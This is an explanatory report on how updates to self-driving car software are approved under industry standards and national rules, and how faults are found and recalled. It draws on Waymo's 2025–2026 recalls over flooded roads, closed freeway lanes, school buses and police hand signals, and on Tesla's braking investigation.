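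Philip Koopman, the researcher who warned about the long tail of surprises, raises a different objection, that a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptable, for example if it moves risk from passengers to pedestrians or drives recklessly in particular situations. Waymo's list partly addresses this objection because it has separate criteria for traffic rules and for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. How well it does so depends on the targets, which are unpublished.

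Another problem is that the same company writes the criteria, collects the evidence and makes the decision. Waymo has a method for assessing the credibility of its own safety case, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). An internal check can find weak arguments, but the people doing it are under the same commercial pressure to release the software as the rest of the company.

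Other developers also struggle to decide when to stop testing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries. They found no fixed sequence of tests, and important gaps in how companies judge whether their evidence is comprehensive and convincing. The researchers found seven of the nine experts through their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. But Waymo also says the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness.

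### What the standards add

Five standards cover different parts of the problem:

| Standard | Subject | A question it raises about the flood update |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electronics and software | Can the car still stop if the computer running the network fails? |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough, or people foreseeably misuse it | In what light does the network take deep water for wet asphalt? |
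| UL 4600 | The contents of a safety case for an automated vehicle | Which claims does the update affect, and what would show that they are false? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Do the training images represent the floods in the ODD, and did the test images stay separate? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system | Do the car, its backup systems and its remote staff cope together? |

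ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, which is the largest gap in ISO 26262 for learned software. A network may drive into a flood while running as its developer trained it, on a computer with no fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds detail on data and training that the older standards lack. UL 4600, whose main author is Koopman, is broader and lists topics that the developer must either address or explain omitting.

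None of the five sets a limit on how many flooded roads a car may enter per million miles. A developer could follow them all and still release a poor network, if it set weak targets or chose unrepresentative tests. All five are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

### Who has to approve the update

The same flood update might need a government's permission in one country and only the developer's own decision in another. The position at the start of December 2026 was broadly as follows:

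| Jurisdiction | Approval before the update reaches cars | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 156 | The approval authority, if the update affects something it approved; otherwise the manufacturer | EU rules require reporting on automated vehicles in service |
| Britain | Ministers authorise self-driving vehicles under the 2024 Act, once the scheme is in operation | The authorised company has continuing duties, including reporting |
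| China | The industry ministry, for updates to automated-driving functions | The manufacturer remains responsible for monitoring and recalls |
| California | The state motor-vehicle department, for the permit and for wider operating limits, but not for each new version | Crash reports, and police notices of traffic violations |
| US federal government | Nobody | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

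UN Regulation 156 came into force on 22 January 2021, according to Lexploria's copy. It requires manufacturers to run a software update management system, a documented process for identifying, checking and delivering updates. A manufacturer must hold a certificate for that process when it applies for approval, according to the text reposted by Glama. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything in the vehicle's existing approval. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval before releasing the update.

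This procedure suits a change that engineers can trace to one function. It is weaker for a retrained network, because the manufacturer decides whether the authority needs to review the change, and retraining may affect functions the manufacturer didn't expect to change. Governments are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* (2026) lists a plan for numbering approval extensions to account for updates.

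The new UN regulation on automated driving will add an assessment of the safety case itself. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, together with Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation should take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The treaty notice supports the later date, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July and the regulation takes effect six months after that unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. It was not yet in force in early December.

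GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the regulation relies more on the safety case than on tests with fixed pass marks, so it matters a great deal what assessors may ask for. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed letting assessors demand evidence on scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests. Under this proposal, an assessor could ask for evidence on a flooded road at night if the developer had tested only by day.

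The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. As originally published, they require manufacturers to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime and to maintain a safety management system. The evidence therefore has to cover later versions of the system as well as the one the authority first examined.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it drives as safely as a careful and competent human. A company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and ministers can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves most of the detail on software changes to later regulations.

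China has the most explicit rule on updates. Since 2021 its industry ministry has forbidden manufacturers to add or change automated-driving functions by over-the-air update without approval, and a mandatory standard on software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Rules for the driving itself are not yet in force. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says that national standards will set more detailed requirements than the UN text for level 3 and level 4 systems. By June the standards had been drafted and the approval procedure had begun, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), an article on the state portal China.org.cn.

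In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal safety standard sets requirements for how a learned network drives, so the developer can send out the flood update without showing NHTSA its tests. The agency can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would give it more information about participating driverless fleets. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session reports, the American delegation said in January 2026 that it intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. A country that votes for a global regulation must consider adopting it into its own law but doesn't have to adopt it.

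California also requires a state permit for driverless services. A developer needs the department's approval to extend its service to conditions or areas outside the permit, but it can release a new network within those limits without approval. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the state another record of how a new version behaves.

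## Watching the fleet in service and correcting faults

A developer's tests and trial cars miss some faults, so the developer and the regulator have to find them after release. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its driving software over how it handled school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police hand signals. Its cars made similar mistakes after the first corrections for school buses, floods and closed lanes.

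### How faults come to light

The Standing General Order from the US regulator NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A typical report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the weather, the type of road, the car's movement, its software version, and whether it was within its ODD, the conditions it is designed to drive in. Another on Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo car in Dallas that touched a construction sign at 13 mph. The companies write these reports themselves, and the reports don't establish who was at fault.

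A single report can start a federal investigation. NHTSA opened one in January 2026 over a report of a crash that injured a child (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

When a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report, so NHTSA may have to learn of it in another way. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for its investigation into Waymo. An Atlanta television station had shown a video of one car passing a bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding 2 million a week.

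The developer can look for such cases in its own logs. A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity, tied to a claim in the safety case, with a limit that triggers a review. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and normally passes one illegally. With a limit of five illegal passes a week, chance alone will trigger a review about once every five years. If an update quadruples the rate, the count will reach five in 37% of weeks, so the developer will notice after about three weeks on average. With a limit of three, the developer would usually notice within two weeks, but would also get a false alarm about every 12 weeks. Like the triggers that save clips for retraining, the indicator misses any violation that its software doesn't detect.

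Complaints, police citations and passengers' accounts don't depend on the developer's software. For example, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. But outsiders report only what they see, so a district that doesn't check for such cases won't report any.

### How a software recall works

A car can be recalled without going to a workshop. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that a US manufacturer must notify NHTSA once it decides that a defect affects safety, even if it has already fixed every car. Waymo's software had sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo updated all the affected cars by late December 2024 and issued the recall months later.

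The manufacturer files a report that describes the defect, the number of vehicles, the sequence of events and the remedy. If it files before it has a final remedy, NHTSA asks for an amended report that describes the remedy, as it did in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The letter also requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. If the fault seems to persist, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

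Until the software is ready, the developer can close roads in the map, suspend service in heavy rain or keep the cars off freeways. These limits narrow the operational design domain without changing how the network drives, so they can take effect within hours. They work well for a condition that the developer can locate in advance, such as a planned road closure, and less well for a flood that nobody forecast.

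California adopted rules in April 2026 that let its Department of Motor Vehicles restrict part of a company's service. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. Since the software had detected the water, the fault lay at least partly in how it decided what to do next, and better detection alone might not have stopped the car.

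Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes the same day to restrict its service at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its internal Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The filing describes only limits on where and when the cars could drive, though some accounts call the correction a software update. In May Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

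A Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The limits may not have applied to that street, because they covered only faster roads and periods of elevated risk.

During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked junctions. One stood in the middle of a flooded crossing while other drivers went round it. Another stopped in the road, and its passenger was told to stay inside. Waymo then paused the service until conditions and the forecast improved.

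Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but it can leave a passenger stranded and block an ambulance. The videos don't show whether the water was too deep to cross or the cars were too cautious. Either way, Waymo suspended the service only after cars got stuck, so its weather controls didn't keep them off those streets in time.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled known closures. On 18 May seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

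Passenger Elliot Slade said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up as it approached construction signs and lights. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no injuries in the 13 cases.

Waymo said in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both. More training images of cones could help with recognition, but would do little for a car that detects the cones and drives between them to avoid something else. The filing doesn't give the number of entries into construction zones due to each cause.

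Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and updated their software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow down when the car might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to the filing. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The June date may refer to driving without passengers.

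The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo recorded no collisions or injuries in these 11 cases.

Three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and several officers had to block it with their cars.

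California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to a department spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The order became public on 17 November, so some reports suggest a later date. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing.

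Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, which the order didn't require. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The recall has no final remedy, so for now the vehicles are staying off freeways.

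### Stopped school buses

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this had caused no known problem with school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. This is a clear example of the side effects discussed in the previous section, because a change to prediction made an existing yielding behaviour dangerous.

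Waymo installed the release across most of the fleet in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated why such cases had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo then sent out a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, between 5 and 17 November. The Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

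The monitoring seems to have worked quickly here, but Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city's school district since May 2025. The release that Waymo blames came three months after that date, so any case from before the release must have had another cause.

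Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That would have kept the cars away from most school buses while Waymo checked its fix, but also stopped the service for just over eight hours on a school day. Waymo refused because it believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

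Violations continued after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, and Austin issued a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in the city from 12 and 14 January 2026, among others.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's 2025 update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

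That is encouraging, though the months since March include the summer holidays. Peña said in January that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). If they met 3,000 buses a week over 20 school weeks, they had 60,000 encounters without a citation. By the 3/*n* rule, the citation rate is then probably below 1 in 20,000. The violation rate could be several times higher, since a car gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation.

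### Hand signals and smoke

On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The most detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms the collision and that the officer was hidden from the car.

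The car had interpreted the signal correctly but didn't keep following it, so a test that checks whether the network recognises a raised hand in each image would have missed the fault. To catch it, a test has to hide the officer after the signal and check that the car still waits.

Waymo began releasing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision. The cars already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, as with the school bus recall.

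Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on developers to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. Smoke can hide the road as fog does, but firefighters, hoses and stopped emergency vehicles are also more likely to be nearby. A car that treats smoke as fog and only slows down could still get in their way.

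### A fault that became less common

Tesla's unexpected braking is a more favourable case. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after drivers of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that their cars had slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph, but none stopped completely or left its lane. Complaints had risen when Tesla replaced its combined radar and camera system with cameras alone.

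Tesla released updates in 2022 to reduce the braking. There were 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before NHTSA closed the investigation in July. The agency's reasons for closing it included the decline in incidents and the low hazard.

The count covers a fixed group of cars, so fleet growth doesn't affect it. But it may have fallen because owners drove less with the assistance on or stopped bothering to complain. The decline from 2024 to 2026 also came well after the 2022 updates, so it doesn't show how much those updates contributed. Software that brakes less often without cause may also brake less often for real hazards, which is one of the questions in NHTSA's separate investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings.

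### What the corrections achieved

The table shows how long each correction took from the incident that prompted it or, for school buses, from the first known case:

| Fault | Correction | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, April 2026 | Limits on weather and roads | Same day | Another car entered a flooded street in Atlanta; cars got stuck in San Francisco |
| Closed lanes, May 2026 | Freeway pause, then new software | One day for the pause, six weeks for the software | 11 more entries in the autumn |
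| Closed lanes, November 2026 | No driverless freeway trips | Days | No final remedy yet |
| School buses, September 2025 | New software | Eight weeks | More violations, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Hand signals, May 2026 | New software | Six months | Too recent to judge |
| Tesla's unexpected braking | New software | Updates in 2022 | Incidents fell to three in early 2026 |

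Imposing limits on driving was much faster than releasing new software. A complete ban on freeway trips is certain to prevent freeway incursions for as long as it lasts, while the flood limits depended on predicting where the water would be. Neither kind of limit makes the car better at handling these conditions the next time it meets them.

Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the June update, and they still committed some school-bus violations after the update meant to prevent them. Both updates may have prevented many other cases, and the later mistakes may have had different causes. Waymo's filings describe how the new software should behave but don't specify whether the company retrained the network or added rules to override it, so outsiders can't use these cases to judge whether retraining works better than rules.

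The cases don't provide failure rates either. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If they drove the same number of freeway miles per day in both periods, the rate per mile fell by about 20%. If they drove three times as many per day in the autumn, it fell by about 73%. Waymo hasn't published the mileage, which would in any case be much less useful than the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

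The 24 entries aren't independent. Five of the spring cases happened on one day and seven on another, which suggests that several cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. A closure on a busy route could produce ten entries before anyone reacted, and an equally confusing one on a quiet route might produce none. Counting the different closures that misled the cars would better show how widespread the fault is.

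Crash counts can rise while crash rates fall. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

Waymo responds to these cases by citing its overall record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The earlier comparison of crash rates supports that claim for surface streets, and none of the recalls contradicts it. But the 11 autumn entries caused no collisions, so they don't raise the crash rate. Even a car that speeds past a road worker a metre away adds a crash-free mile to Waymo's record. Regulators therefore have good reason to count violations and near misses as well as crashes.

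Recalls are hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. When Waymo filed the school-bus recall, none of its cars still ran the faulty version. NHTSA now has to judge the 2025 remedy from the behaviour of cars that have probably been updated several times since. Waymo supports further talks on how recalls should work for such software, according to ÉcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

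In California, Waymo has to show that it has taken "effective corrective actions" before its driverless cars can return to the freeways. The DMV hasn't said publicly how much evidence that requires. If the standard were 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the cars would need to handle about 3,000 different closures without entering any. The closures would have to be different because 50 cars with the same software passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one car. Waymo can collect some of this evidence with human drivers on board, which the ban allows.
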